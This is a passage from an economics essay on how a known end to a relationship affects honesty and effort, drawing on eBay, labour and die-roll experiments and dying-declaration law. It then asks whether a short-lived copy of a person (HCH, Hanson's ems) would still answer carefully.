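Buyers on eBay rate sellers after a purchase, and later buyers can see the ratings. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu collected the histories of eBay sellers and found that when a seller got a first negative rating, sales went from growing by 5 percent a week to shrinking by 8 percent a week. A seller who planned to stay therefore had a reason to describe goods accurately and send them promptly. Sellers received more negative ratings just before they left the site than their average over their whole time selling.

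One explanation is that sellers plan their exit. A seller who intends to stop next month can send inferior goods, or none, because the complaints will arrive when she no longer needs a reputation. But poor ratings may instead lead to the exit, when a seller has a run of bad luck, is rated poorly, loses customers and gives up. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, so this must account for at least some of the pattern.

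A third possibility is that the seller has found a full-time job and has less time to answer messages and pack parcels. Her customers are just as dissatisfied, even though she hasn't decided to exploit them. Ratings alone can't show whether a seller was dishonest, unlucky or busy, so one would also need to know when sellers decided to leave. If ratings worsened only after that decision, and mostly on expensive items where cheating is profitable, lost incentive would be the most likely cause.

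Of the three groups, the mayors provide the best evidence that a known end by itself makes conduct worse, because the law decides when they must leave. Executives often have some influence over when they leave, and sellers have complete control. Researchers can control endings more closely in the laboratory, but the stakes are a few euros and the relationships last about two hours.

### Holding back some of the pay

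An employer can discourage slacking at the end of a job by paying for good work afterwards. In the earlier example, Ann slacked for the last four weeks. Suppose Ben holds back some of her pay and gives it to her on the day she leaves, unless he has caught her slacking. In her last week she compares the €60 she saves by slacking with a one in four chance of losing the payment, so any payment of more than €240 keeps her careful. It also keeps her careful in every earlier week, because she loses it if he dismisses her. In general, the payment has to exceed what the worker saves by slacking divided by the chance of getting caught.

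Ben can take the money from Ann's wages or ask her to post it as a bond when she starts. He can also pay her less than she produces when she is young and more when she is old. The economist Edward Lazear proposed that companies pay older employees well partly for this reason. The theory also explains why an employer might insist on a retirement age, since it needs to know when it can stop paying people more than they produce.

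Brown and colleagues cite studies of company records in which pay rises strongly with length of service, but individual productivity explains little of the increase. This pattern is consistent with employers deferring pay, but it could also reflect habit or union agreements. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Huck, Seltzer and Wallace in which deferred pay increased effort.

Deferred pay gives the employer an end-game problem too. Once Ann has done the work, Ben gains by accusing her of slacking and keeping the €240. A court may be able to enforce a written pension promise, but if Ben can withhold the pension for poor work that only he can observe, Ann has to trust him. He may be more trustworthy if other employees will hear how he treated her.

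The payment also has to come late enough for bad work to be discovered first. If Ann's mistakes usually take a year to appear, a payment on her last day does little to prevent them. Requiring an executive to keep shares after retirement handles this delay better than an annual bonus does, and Dechow and Sloan's finding about share ownership suggests that such arrangements can help. The copy can't collect a deferred payment, although the person it was copied from could.

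### Generous wages near retirement

A firm can also pay an employee generously in advance and rely on her wish to return the favor. It has less need to do this early in her career, when she has reason to believe its promise of a bonus for good work. If the firm broke that promise, she would stop working hard, and it would lose many years of her effort. As she approaches retirement, the firm has less to lose by cheating her, so its promises become less credible. It then has more reason to pay her in advance, because she doesn't have to trust a promise about money she already has.

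In Vienna, when partners changed and no firm could promise anything, firms earned an average of 19.4 guilders a round by offering generous wages, compared with the 9.9 they would have earned by paying a selfish worker the minimum. Suppose a firm can expect the same gain in the last round with its long-term worker, but only if it has treated her fairly. Breaking a promise in round nine would then lose it 9.5 guilders, so a promised bonus of up to that amount is credible. Reciprocity in the last round can therefore support ordinary incentives in earlier rounds, even for a selfish firm. The unraveling argument fails here because the worker's response in the last round depends on how the firm has behaved.

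This works only if enough employees are reciprocators. Paying more to the eleven workers in Vienna who chose the minimum effort in the last round would have been a waste, unless some of them were unhappy with their wage. A firm may know an employee's character better after thirty years than after ten rounds, but the workers who slacked only at the very end show that a good record can be misleading.

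Higher pay has also raised effort less in field experiments than in laboratory games. *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*, a survey, concludes that high wages generally raise effort only a little outside the laboratory, and that many people take the money without working harder. *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006) tested pay gifts in two temporary jobs and found the clearest gain in effort in the first few hours, so a pay rise five years before retirement might well have lost its effect by the final week.

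The experiments in *Addressing the Lab-Field Debate with Laboratory Gift Exchange Experiments* help explain the difference. Workers were more likely to work harder in return for a generous wage when they were rich relative to the firm, when their effort produced much more than it cost them, or when they had fewer levels of effort to choose from. The first condition may not hold at a large company, where an employee may not feel the company needs her help. But the second can hold in almost any job, particularly at the end, when an hour spent explaining unfinished work to a successor might save them several days.

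## Honesty and care between people who will not meet again

Most of the workers and players described so far had a reason to keep a partner happy until the last round. Strangers who deal with each other only once never have that reason, so any good conduct between them must have another source. Most of the evidence above also concerns cooperation and effort, but a good answer to a question requires both honesty and care, and a person can show one without the other.

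### Rolling a die in private

Lying is hard to measure, because a researcher who can check people's answers gives them a reason to be honest. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) avoided this problem by asking students in Zurich to roll a die privately at the end of unrelated experiments and report the result on a computer. Students received as many Swiss francs as the number they reported (a franc was worth about 80 US cents), except that a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. Only the first roll counted, but they told students to roll several more times to check that the die was fair, so no one could tell from the die afterwards what the first roll had been.

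Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied. But a fair die lands on each number a sixth of the time, so the researchers could see how far the group's claims departed from that. The table shows what 389 students claimed the first time they took part.

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual share of students** | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
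| **Share if all were honest** | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Hardly anyone would lie to get nothing, so the 6.4 percent of students who claimed zero were presumably telling the truth. Only one roll in six is a 6, the roll that paid nothing, so about 39 percent of the students would have admitted to rolling it. Five francs was claimed by 35 percent, about 18 percentage points more than chance would produce. A sixth of those determined to claim five would have rolled a 5 anyway, so the researchers multiplied this excess by 6/5 and concluded that at most 22 percent would lie to get the maximum.

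Other students lied by less than they could have. More of them claimed four francs than would have if everyone had been honest, so some must have rolled a number that paid less and still passed up the last franc, perhaps because a 4 looked less suspicious. The average claim was 3.52 francs. It would have been 2.50 if everyone had been honest and 5 if everyone had claimed the maximum, so the students as a group took about 40 percent of what they could have gained by lying.

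The pattern changed little under other conditions. Students lied about as much when the payoffs were three times as high. They claimed slightly less when the rest of the five francs went to another student instead of staying with the researchers, but with about 80 students in each group, this could easily be chance. In another version, students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the remainder, sealed, into a box by the door, so nobody could learn what an individual had claimed. In this group, 33 percent took all five francs, compared with 29 percent of students whose envelopes the researchers could trace, which was not a significant difference either.

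Some students might have claimed less than five francs to avoid looking greedy rather than because they minded lying. To check this, the researchers let 34 students choose a payoff between zero and five francs without rolling a die. Eighty-five percent took all five, so few of them minded looking greedy when they didn't have to lie.

Experience made people less honest. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share who claimed four or five francs rose from 52 to 77 percent. Some may have worried the first time that the researchers had a hidden way of catching them, and stopped worrying when nothing happened.

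### Ninety studies, and two reasons for honesty

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies that used this method or close variants such as coin flips, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. They rescaled the results so that a group of honest people scores 0 and a group who all claim the highest payoff scores 1. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment that pays at most a dollar, honest people would take home 50 cents on average, and the subjects took home 62.

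The most that people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, but the amount made almost no difference to what they reported. Subjects who reported many times within one experiment claimed somewhat less than others, whereas the students who returned in Zurich claimed more. Repeated coin flips also help show whether an individual lied, because winning thirty times in a row by luck is almost impossible. Abeler and colleagues report that fewer than one subject in twenty claimed to win every time.

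Many motives could produce these results. Abeler and colleagues modelled a long list of them mathematically and found eleven models that fitted the pooled data. They then ran new experiments with 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford to choose between these eleven.

In one experiment, students drew a chip from an envelope of fifty and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. Five of the chips were worth £10 for one group of students, and thirty were for another. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 students in each should have drawn a £4 chip, but 80 reported one in the first group and 43 in the second. If nobody lied to get less, 39 percent of the students who drew a £4 chip lied in the first group and 67 percent in the second. Someone who simply dislikes lying would be equally likely to lie in either group, but someone who cares how the claim looks would lie more readily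 in the second, where a claim of £10 is easier to believe.

Students were less influenced by what they thought others had done. The researchers led one group to believe that about 41 percent of earlier participants had reported £10, and another that 62 percent had. In the first group, 55 percent then reported £10 themselves, compared with 49 percent in the second. This counts against the idea that people lie because they think everyone else does, although the experiment could have missed an effect of less than about 15 percentage points.

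The last experiment varied whether anyone could discover the truth. Students drew a number from one to ten that determined how many pounds they should get. Some drew a chip in private. For others, a computer drew and recorded the number, and they took their own coins from an envelope at a desk they had picked unsupervised. The researchers could later see whether the person at a given desk had lied, but not who had sat there. The students in the computer group had no punishment to fear, yet they claimed significantly less than those who drew in private. None of the students in the computer group took fewer coins than they were entitled to.

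Only two of the models passed every test. In both, people dislike lying and want to be seen as honest. In one, they care how likely an observer is to think they lied. In the other, they care what the observer will conclude about how much they mind lying.

A person who dislikes lying will dislike it even if nobody ever reads what they wrote. A person who wants to be seen as honest needs an observer, but not one they expect to deal with again. The students at the recorded desks seem to have wanted the researcher's good opinion, even though the researcher didn't know their names and they could gain nothing from it. Wanting to be seen as honest therefore differs from building a reputation in a repeated game.

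The simplest model that Abeler and colleagues fitted to the data gives a rough idea of how much each motive matters in a game that pays 1 to 6 units for the number reported. In the model, telling any lie bothers people as much as losing 3 units. Making a claim that looks suspicious bothers them as much as losing up to 12 more, depending on how much they care about looking suspicious and how likely it is that someone who makes that claim is lying. With both motives included, the model predicts that people will take about a quarter of the possible gain, as they do in the pooled data.

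If nobody will see the claim, only the first cost remains. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 will report a 6, because gaining 5 or 4 units is worth a cost of 3. Everyone else will tell the truth, assuming that people who roll a 3, who are indifferent, do so too. The average claim is then 5 units, compared with 3.5 for honest people and 6 for full liars, so people take 60 percent of the possible gain. In this model, losing the audience makes people much less honest when a lie would gain them a lot but leaves them honest when it would gain them little.

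Abeler and colleagues chose these numbers to show that a simple model can fit the data. Real people differ in how much they mind lying. In *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig (2024) have since developed a way to measure the two motives separately in each person. They found several distinct types of people, in fairly similar proportions across samples.

### Answers that are not quite lies

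Most questions worth asking are harder to answer than what number a die showed, and they leave more room for excuses. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people lied more if they rolled a die three times than if they rolled it once, although only the first roll counted. Someone who had seen a 6 on the second roll could tell themselves that reporting it was hardly a lie. Online versions of the experiment have given mixed results.

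A person answering a difficult question nearly always has an excuse of this kind. They can leave out a doubt, or state a guess more confidently than it deserves, without writing anything they know to be false. Shalvi and colleagues report that people who mislead by omission tend to consider it less wrong than lying, though the people they mislead often disagree. The die-roll results may therefore overstate how honest people would be in a long written answer.

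In another way, these experiments may understate honesty, because they pay people to lie. Someone who answers a question about a lemma, for example, usually gains only the time saved by not finding the true answer, so the main temptation is to skip the work.

### Two shifts in a call centre

For *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity*, Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2017) hired 195 people in Germany to conduct a telephone survey for a university. They worked two shifts of three and a half hours, a week apart. The advertisement said there would be no further work, and a message before the second shift repeated this. Workers sat in single offices, could take breaks at any time and received €40 on arrival at each shift. Once the second shift began, they had therefore received all the money they would get from this employer. Of those who later answered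 a questionnaire, 94 percent said they had believed there would be no more work, and nobody had asked for a reference.

In the first shift, workers called an average of 90 working phone numbers. In the second, those who had heard nothing of any dismissals made about 8 percent fewer calls and spent about 16 percent less time on the phone. They still did most of the work, though they had nothing to gain by it and a selfish worker would have taken the €40 and made no calls. The small drop isn't necessarily an end-game effect. The novelty may have worn off, and no group expected a third shift, so there is no group to compare them with.

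When some workers arrived for the second shift, they learned from a different note on their desks that the employer had laid off some of their colleagues, chosen at random, to reduce costs. The researchers had really dismissed about a fifth of this group, but later paid those people the €40 anyway. The workers who remained lost nothing and had already been paid. They made 19 percent fewer calls than in the first shift and spent 29 percent less time on the phone. Heinz and colleagues estimate that the news of the layoffs reduced both measures by about 12 percent.

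A third group, told only that there would be fewer staff, worked as much as the group with no dismissals, so the empty offices did not cause the drop. Workers who knew about the layoffs started calling about eight minutes later than the others and stopped about twelve minutes earlier. They also seem to have tried less hard on the phone. When someone answered, they completed an interview 15 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent among workers who knew only that there were fewer staff. They rated the managers' competence as highly as other workers did, but were less satisfied with how the managers had treated their colleagues.

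Like Paul the saboteur, these workers responded to past treatment when they no longer had a future with the employer. Their response was much milder than his, and they were reacting to harm done to other people. The effect was still about as large as the biggest that earlier field experiments had found among workers whose own pay had been cut. An employer's earlier conduct can evidently affect how carefully people work on the last day, but most of the call-centre workers' effort didn't depend on it.

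In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2022) studied why people work for an employer they owe nothing. According to an early version of the study, they hired 446 people for a single task and varied the pay per piece, whether the employer benefited from the work, and by how much. People worked even when they earned nothing extra, but they did not work harder when their work was worth more to the employer.

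Someone who cares about the employer's gains should work harder when those gains are larger. The workers behaved more like people who enjoy helping regardless of how much they help, a motive economists call warm glow. The second movers at Northwestern University behaved similarly, returning cooperation about equally often whether doing so was cheap or expensive. People motivated by warm glow might take no more care over an important question than over a trivial one, even if a careful answer would save the asker a month of work.

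DellaVigna and colleagues also surprised workers with gifts. The gifts did not make people work faster, but made them more willing to stay and do extra work. The researchers found that people generally respond to incentives much more in how long they work than in how fast, which partly explains the difference. Much of the effect of the call centre layoffs also came from people starting late and leaving early. Disappointed or grateful people may find it easier to change how long they work than how hard.

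### The word of a dying person

Courts have long treated the lack of a future as a reason to believe someone. They normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement used to prove what it asserts, partly because the other side can't question the speaker. But they make an exception for dying declarations, which are certain statements by people who believed they were about to die.

The classic explanation comes from *R v Woodcock*, a London murder trial of 1789. Silvia Woodcock had told a magistrate that her husband had beaten her, and she died about two days later. The judge, Chief Baron Eyre, let the jury consider her statement. He reasoned that when people are dying and have given up hope of surviving, "every motive to falsehood is silenced", and the solemnity of their situation binds them as firmly as an oath. Although she had said little about whether she expected to die, he thought she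 must have known that she would.

In US federal courts, Rule 804(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence now governs such statements. It applies only in civil cases and homicide prosecutions, and only if the speaker can't testify. The speaker must have been talking about the cause or circumstances of a death they believed was imminent, but they need not actually have died. In *Shepard v United States* (1933), the Supreme Court rejected a woman's statement that her husband had poisoned her, because she still had some hope of recovery when she made it.

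Eyre reasoned that a dying person has nothing left to gain by lying, and also that she expects God to judge her. For a believer, death is hardly a last round. In *Carver v United States* (1897), the Supreme Court accepted that a defendant could discredit a dying declaration by showing that the speaker did not believe in rewards and punishments after death. The committee that drafted the federal rules conceded that the religious argument had lost its force for some people, but thought that powerful psychological pressures remained.

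Critics reply that a dying man can still have motives to lie. He may want revenge on an old enemy or blame a stranger to protect his son, and he has no perjury charge or hostile questioning to fear. He may also be sincere but wrong. Someone who has been shot may not have seen who fired, and after losing a lot of blood he may agree with whatever name a bystander suggests. Eyre's argument is only about deliberate lies, so it doesn't rule out these mistakes.

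Lawmakers don't seem fully confident that approaching death makes people truthful either. If it did, dying declarations should be as useful in a burglary trial as in a murder trial. The House Judiciary Committee limited the exception in criminal cases to homicide because it did not consider these statements among the most reliable kinds of hearsay. It accepted them in homicide cases because the need for evidence is exceptional when the victim may be the only witness. England has largely stopped relying on the speaker's state of mind. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, courts can admit many statements by witnesses who have since died, whether or not they expected to die.

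### Motives to deceive that need a future

Eyre's first idea applies well beyond deathbeds, because people tell many lies for a later benefit. Suppose Ann advises Ben on his business, and he asks her whether his plan for a new shop will work. She thinks it will fail, but praising it would make her 20 percentage points more likely to get his next contract, which is worth €10,000 to her. Flattering him is therefore worth €2,000. If she is retiring tomorrow, it is worth nothing, and even a slight dislike of lying is enough to make her tell him the truth.

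People who hide their views out of fear or ambition also have less reason to do so when a relationship is ending. An employee who worries that she will lose her job if she points out her manager's mistake can safely do so on her last day. A junior analyst who agrees with everything his boss says because he hopes to be promoted has no reason to keep agreeing once he has resigned, unless he wants a reference.

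Other motives for lying can outlast the relationship. Shalvi and colleagues list spite, loyalty and the wish to spare someone's feelings among the reasons why people lie outside the laboratory, and none of these depends on meeting again. An ending may even strengthen the wish to spare someone's feelings. People are more willing to excuse a kind lie when the listener could learn nothing useful from the truth, and a friend who is leaving for good may prefer to tell a comforting lie.

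To measure how much more honest people become when they no longer need to please someone, researchers would need to compare the advice people give in the middle of a relationship with the advice they give at its end, on questions where the truth is unwelcome. The die-roll experiments can't show this because their subjects had nothing to gain by pleasing the researcher.

They would also need to measure care separately from frankness, because an ending can affect the two in opposite ways. While Ann still wants Ben's next contract, she has a reason to flatter him, but also a reason to spend an afternoon checking his figures in case he later finds a mistake. On her last day she has neither reason, so she may barely look at the figures and then tell him frankly that the plan will fail.

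## Whether a copy about to be deleted has reason to answer well

A copy that answers its only question has even less to look forward to than Ann on her last day, because she at least goes home with her pay. Suppose it is a literal copy of Hugh, meaning a running duplicate of his mind with all his memories and motives. It knows that the operator will delete it once it has answered. The case for expecting a bad answer goes like this:

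1. After the copy answers, nothing can reward or punish it.
2. Answering carefully costs it something.
3. Its care always depended on reward, punishment or an expected return.
4. Nothing takes the place of these motives.

Therefore the copy will answer carelessly or dishonestly.

If all four premises are true, the copy will be careless, but it won't necessarily be dishonest, because the reply that takes the least effort is often an honest one, such as "I don't know" or "I haven't checked". The copy has no job to protect by pretending that it did the work, so it would lie only from some motive that deletion doesn't remove, such as spite or a wish to look clever to whoever reads the answer. This difference matters in HCH because a copy told that nobody has checked a lemma knows not to rely on it.

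### What can still happen after the answer

The first premise leaves out the original Hugh, who lives on after the operator deletes the copy. A grateful asker may pay him or hire him again, and a disappointed one may blame him, much as clients blame a law firm for the mistakes of an associate who has since left. The copy therefore has a reason to answer well if it cares what happens to Hugh.

The economist Robin Hanson expects that a copy about to be deleted would usually have reason to answer well. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he describes someone at a party who has taken a drug that will stop him from remembering it. Towards the end, he might think he is about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember the party. Or he might think he will go on tomorrow and just won't remember tonight. Short-lived copies can take either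 view of themselves, and Hanson predicts that they will take the second, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

What the copy will do depends on which view it holds, whether or not that view is correct. A copy that sees Hugh's future as its own is not in a last round. It is like a man who will forget this afternoon but still have to live with the consequences. A copy that sees itself as a new and separate person may wish Hugh well, as it might a brother, but will probably care less about his pay and reputation. Hugh's opinion before the copying is only a partial guide, since he may have been quite calm about it while he expected to remain the original.

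Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggests ways to make one copy's conduct affect the others. The law could hold all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does. Lenders could refuse to lend to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted on an earlier loan. Under either rule, a copy that was careless before its deletion would harm the other copies, which it might care about.

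The copy may also doubt that the operator will delete it. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future economy that runs on brain emulations, or "ems", which are copies of people. Ems can save a backup of themselves at least every five minutes of experienced time, and courts can use backups to find out what an em knew and intended. An em who cheats just before it ends may therefore leave evidence against itself. Ems also agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations they can't tell from reality. An em in an unusual situation then suspects a test, and Hanson expects this to make it especially loyal. A copy told that it is about to answer its last question is also in an unusual situation.

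### What the copy would gain by shirking

An employee who shirks can rest, leave early or save her energy for the evening, but the copy won't exist later to use any energy it saves. It also can't spend the few extra euros that tempted people in the laboratory, though it could give them to Hugh. All it can gain for itself is a more pleasant last hour, which it might rather spend daydreaming, listening to music or writing a letter to Hugh's wife than checking a lemma. If the room contains nothing but the question, though, the lemma may be the most interesting thing available, and the copy then gives up almost nothing by checking it carefully.

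How much the copy gives up by answering well also depends on how it sees its end. If it thinks that Hugh will merely forget this hour, it gives up about as much by spending the hour checking as it would in any other hour of work, but if it thinks it is about to die, it gives up all the life it has left. It may also be too frightened to concentrate, and then its answer will be poor even if it does its best. None of the experiments on last rounds covers this.

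The timing of the deletion can give the copy a reason to delay or to rush. If the operator deletes it as soon as it submits an answer, a copy that wants to live gains by delaying, and it may keep rechecking the lemma. If the operator deletes it after an hour, whenever it finishes, rushing gives it more free time.

Only the copy still has a choice to make, so even when care takes effort, the exchange is more like a dictator game than a prisoner's dilemma. If the asker has treated the copy well, it is more like the second half of a trust game. If the copy cares enough about the answer, it prefers to be careful despite the effort, so its interests don't conflict with the asker's.

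### Whether its care ever depended on reward

The third premise is partly true of many people. In the last-round experiments described above, much of the cooperation stopped when no future interaction remained. But some people went on cooperating or working with nothing left to gain, so the premise is false as a general claim about people. We can't tell from these experiments whether it is true of Hugh, because a copy of Hugh has his character rather than the average student's.

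Students playing for small sums are also a rough model of a man helping another copy of himself. They dealt with strangers, and they could take home whatever they gained by defecting. In most of the games, a defector gained nearly as much as the partner lost, whereas a copy who answers carelessly may gain far less than the asker loses. These differences suggest that the copy would be more careful than the students. But no student played the last round expecting to stop existing, and it's hard to guess how that would affect people. Some might become unusually conscientious, and others might see no point in anything.

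Perhaps a better comparison is with someone doing his future self a favour. People write themselves reminders, and hardly anyone would write a false one to save a minute. But they also put off going to the dentist and leave the dishes for the morning. A copy that regards the asker as himself might treat him either way.

The reason someone acquired a motive can also differ from what they care about now. Hugh may have learned to check his proofs because a teacher took marks off for mistakes. If a mistake nobody else noticed still bothers him thirty years after he was last marked, his care no longer depends on the teacher.

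### Motives that could take over

Hugh may simply want to know whether the conjecture is true. His copy wants this too, although it will be deleted before the answer is known. People often work for results they will never see, as when someone with a terminal illness finishes a book or puts his affairs in order for his children.

In HCH the asker is usually another copy of Hugh, so the two have the same aims. Shared aims give the answering copy a reason to answer well only when they concern the world, such as settling the conjecture. If each copy also wants a comfortable hour, each wants it for himself. Two copies of a very selfish man would have no reason to help each other, even though they had the same values.

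A careful person may also check his work out of habit. Such habits would be strong in the first minutes after copying, when the copy has just been Hugh at his desk. They are less reliable if the question is long and dull, since the copy then has time to wonder why it should bother. Some people are also in the habit of returning favours only while they expect more dealings, as the Northwestern experiment suggested.

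How the copy feels about having been created for this also matters. If Hugh agreed freely to the copying, the copy remembers agreeing and may feel bound by what seems to it to be its own promise. If the operator copied Hugh without asking, the copy has a serious grievance. The call-centre workers made fewer calls after hearing that their employer had treated other people badly, and the copy has more to complain about than they did. A resentful copy is also more dangerous than a lazy one, because it might supply a proof with a well-hidden mistake instead of just leaving the lemma unproved. Much may depend on whom it blames, since it could hate the operator and still want to help another Hugh.

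### An example with invented numbers

A simple rule shows how these motives might combine. The rule and its numbers are invented purely for illustration. Suppose the copy takes care if

*a* × *b* + *h* + *F* ≥ *c*.

*b* is how much a careful answer benefits the asker, and *a* is the weight the copy gives to that benefit. *h* is the copy's dislike of giving careless or false answers. *F* is the value to the copy of future treatment that depends on its answer, and *c* is the effort a careful answer takes. Throughout the table, *b* is 20, *h* is 1 and *c* is 4.

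| | *a* | *F* | *a* × *b* + *h* + *F* | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Has a future** | 0.1 | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| **Has no future** | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | No |
| **Has no future but cares more about the asker** | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| **Has no future and resents the asker** | −0.1 | 0 | −1 | No |

Someone watching Hugh take care at work could not tell whether he would belong in the second row or the third once his future was gone. With no future, the copy needs a weight of at least 0.15 to answer well, since 0.15 × 20 + 1 = 4. That is only slightly more than the 0.1 in the second row, and a man may well give another copy of himself more weight than he gives a client. The resentful copy would answer badly even if care took no effort, because −1 is less than zero.

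A small chance of a future can be enough to make a copy take care. If the copy in the second row thinks there is a probability *p* that the deletion is only a test, and that its answer will then affect how people treat it, it takes care when 3 + 10*p* is at least 4, so when *p* is at least 10 percent. In the TED talk, Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. In fact, he became a thousand copies every day, each of whom did a two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. If no copy knows which of them will continue, each has a one in a thousand chance, which raises the total only to 3.01, so a plumber in the second row would need a better reason to work carefully.

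The rule makes care all or nothing, but real effort comes in steps. Suppose a quick check takes one unit of effort and secures 15 of the 20 units of benefit, while a thorough check takes three more units of effort and secures the remaining 5. Leaving *h* aside, a copy with a weight of 0.1 gets 1.5 from the quick check, which is more than the effort it takes, but only 0.5 from the extra three units of effort. It will therefore do the quick check and stop, which may be enough for an asker who needs only a rough answer.

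The term *a* × *b* also assumes that people try harder when more is at stake for someone else. The earlier work on warm glow suggests that they may instead get a fixed satisfaction from helping. If that satisfaction is worth 2, the copy in the second row still answers carelessly, however important the question is.

### Copies that choose alike

In a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a different reason to cooperate. He argued that if the players in a symmetrical game are all perfectly rational, they will all reach the same decision. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and since each player prefers the first, each should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. He tested the idea on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others, with payoffs in dollars matching the numbers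 in Ann and Ben's table. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, they would have got $57 each.

Unlike Hofstadter's friends, Hugh's copies have a particular reason to think alike, so a copy deciding whether to be careful can treat its choice as strong evidence of what the others are doing.

Philosophers disagree about whether a copy has reason to cooperate because the other copies are likely to choose as it does. David Lewis argued in 1979 that it does not, because its choice doesn't cause the others' choices and shirking saves it effort whatever they do. Opponents answer that copies who shirk for this reason predictably end up in groups of shirkers. The copies also diverge once they receive different lemmas, and one with a tedious lemma may give up while one with an interesting lemma carries on.

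Even if one accepts Hofstadter's argument, it gives a selfish copy at the bottom of Hugh's tree no reason to be careful. The copies there send all their answers to someone above them, so he would gain nothing from the others' care. He might still ask which rule he would want every Hugh to follow if he didn't yet know his own place in the tree. He would then choose care, since he might turn out to be near the top. But to reason this way, he must already be willing to ignore his knowledge that he is at the bottom.

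The argument makes a much bigger difference for copies who care a little. For the copy in the second row of the table, a careful answer is worth 3 and takes effort that counts as 4. Suppose two such copies answer separate questions for the same asker, and each expects the other to do as it does. Being careful now goes with 40 units of benefit to the asker, which are worth 4 to the copy, and its dislike of careless answers adds 1, for a total of 5. If the copy also gives the other's effort a weight of 0.1, the total effort counts as 4.4. That is less than 5, so both copies answer carefully.

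It can also remove the doubt that prevents cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose one of the thirteen Hughs wants the conjecture settled but thinks each of the others is independently as likely to be careless as careful. His own care helps only if all twelve others are careful, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance, so he has little reason to be careful. If he is sure that they will all choose as he does, his care will always help.

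### Workers who last an afternoon

Most workers in Hanson's em economy are "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire by its close. An em who will work again the next day needs to rest, and someone has to pay for the computer that runs it while it rests. A spur can work for its whole life, which Hanson estimates cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although nobody remembers what the spur learned. He told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that most ems would last only a few hours.

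Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes a calculation from Hanson's book of how long a task should be. Mental fatigue lowers people's performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, and rest restores it at about 1 percent a minute, so workers need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks, spaced an hour or two apart. Hanson concludes that many tasks will last about an hour, and that many of the short-lived copies he calls spurs will too. Their situation is close to that of the copy with one question to answer.

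Hanson's ems earn little more than the cost of running them, so like most poor people they do what they must to survive. Working hard can't save a spur, but it can help the other copies of the same person, whom Hanson calls its clan, to survive. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families, and firms deal with a clan partly because of its reputation.

Selection also makes it more likely that a copy will work well until it is deleted. Hanson argued in 1994 that people who dread ending will turn down jobs in which a copy probably has to end, so they will make fewer copies than people who see ending as like forgetting a party. Slate Star Codex adds that it hardly matters who is right about this, because the people who don't mind will volunteer. Hanson also expects employers to copy conscientious and agreeable people, mostly at a mental age of 50 or more, when people tend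 to lie less.

A spur who is untroubled by deletion may still be careless. If it feels that this hour doesn't count, it might also feel that its work doesn't count. Competition would weed out clans with such spurs only where customers can recognise bad work, as they can when a pipe leaks. If a copy gives a plausible but mistaken opinion on a hard question, nobody may find out for years, and a clan of confident guessers could do very well in the meantime.

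Hanson describes a use for a spur's honesty in its last act. Suppose a president wants to invade a country for secret reasons. A citizen and the president each send a copy into a sealed room, where the president's copy explains everything. The citizen's copy then sends out only a yes or no on whether the reasons were convincing. The citizen can trust this answer if his copy still cares about what he cares about. The president's copy is more worrying. It can invent any evidence it likes, because the details never leave the room and nobody outside can later discover that it lied.

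Spurs don't all have to end, because a retired em can run very slowly at little cost. In an example from Slate Star Codex, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year. Running it at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents a year, which a $10 deposit would cover forever at 1 percent interest. The retired em would experience about one week every twenty years. Hanson warns that slow retirees can't count on living very long in subjective time, because their civilisation may collapse first.

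### Caplan's compliant workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thought Hanson was wrong about which workers employers would copy. He asked on Econlib why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He expected the law to give ems no protection and employers to own them as slaves, and he wrote in another Econlib post that docile slaves are more profitable.

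Caplan also thought that owners would use threats of pain and death. He argued on Econlib that such threats often failed historically because owners didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who kills everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine in ten. An owner of copies can find out what each one can do. In a later post there, Caplan described making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and using the results to set a standard for the rest.

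*Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that workers have already differed widely in how much they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, yet they were recognisably like people today. The reply also argues that research on motivation suggests threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work. Employers who want creativity or careful thought mostly use other methods.

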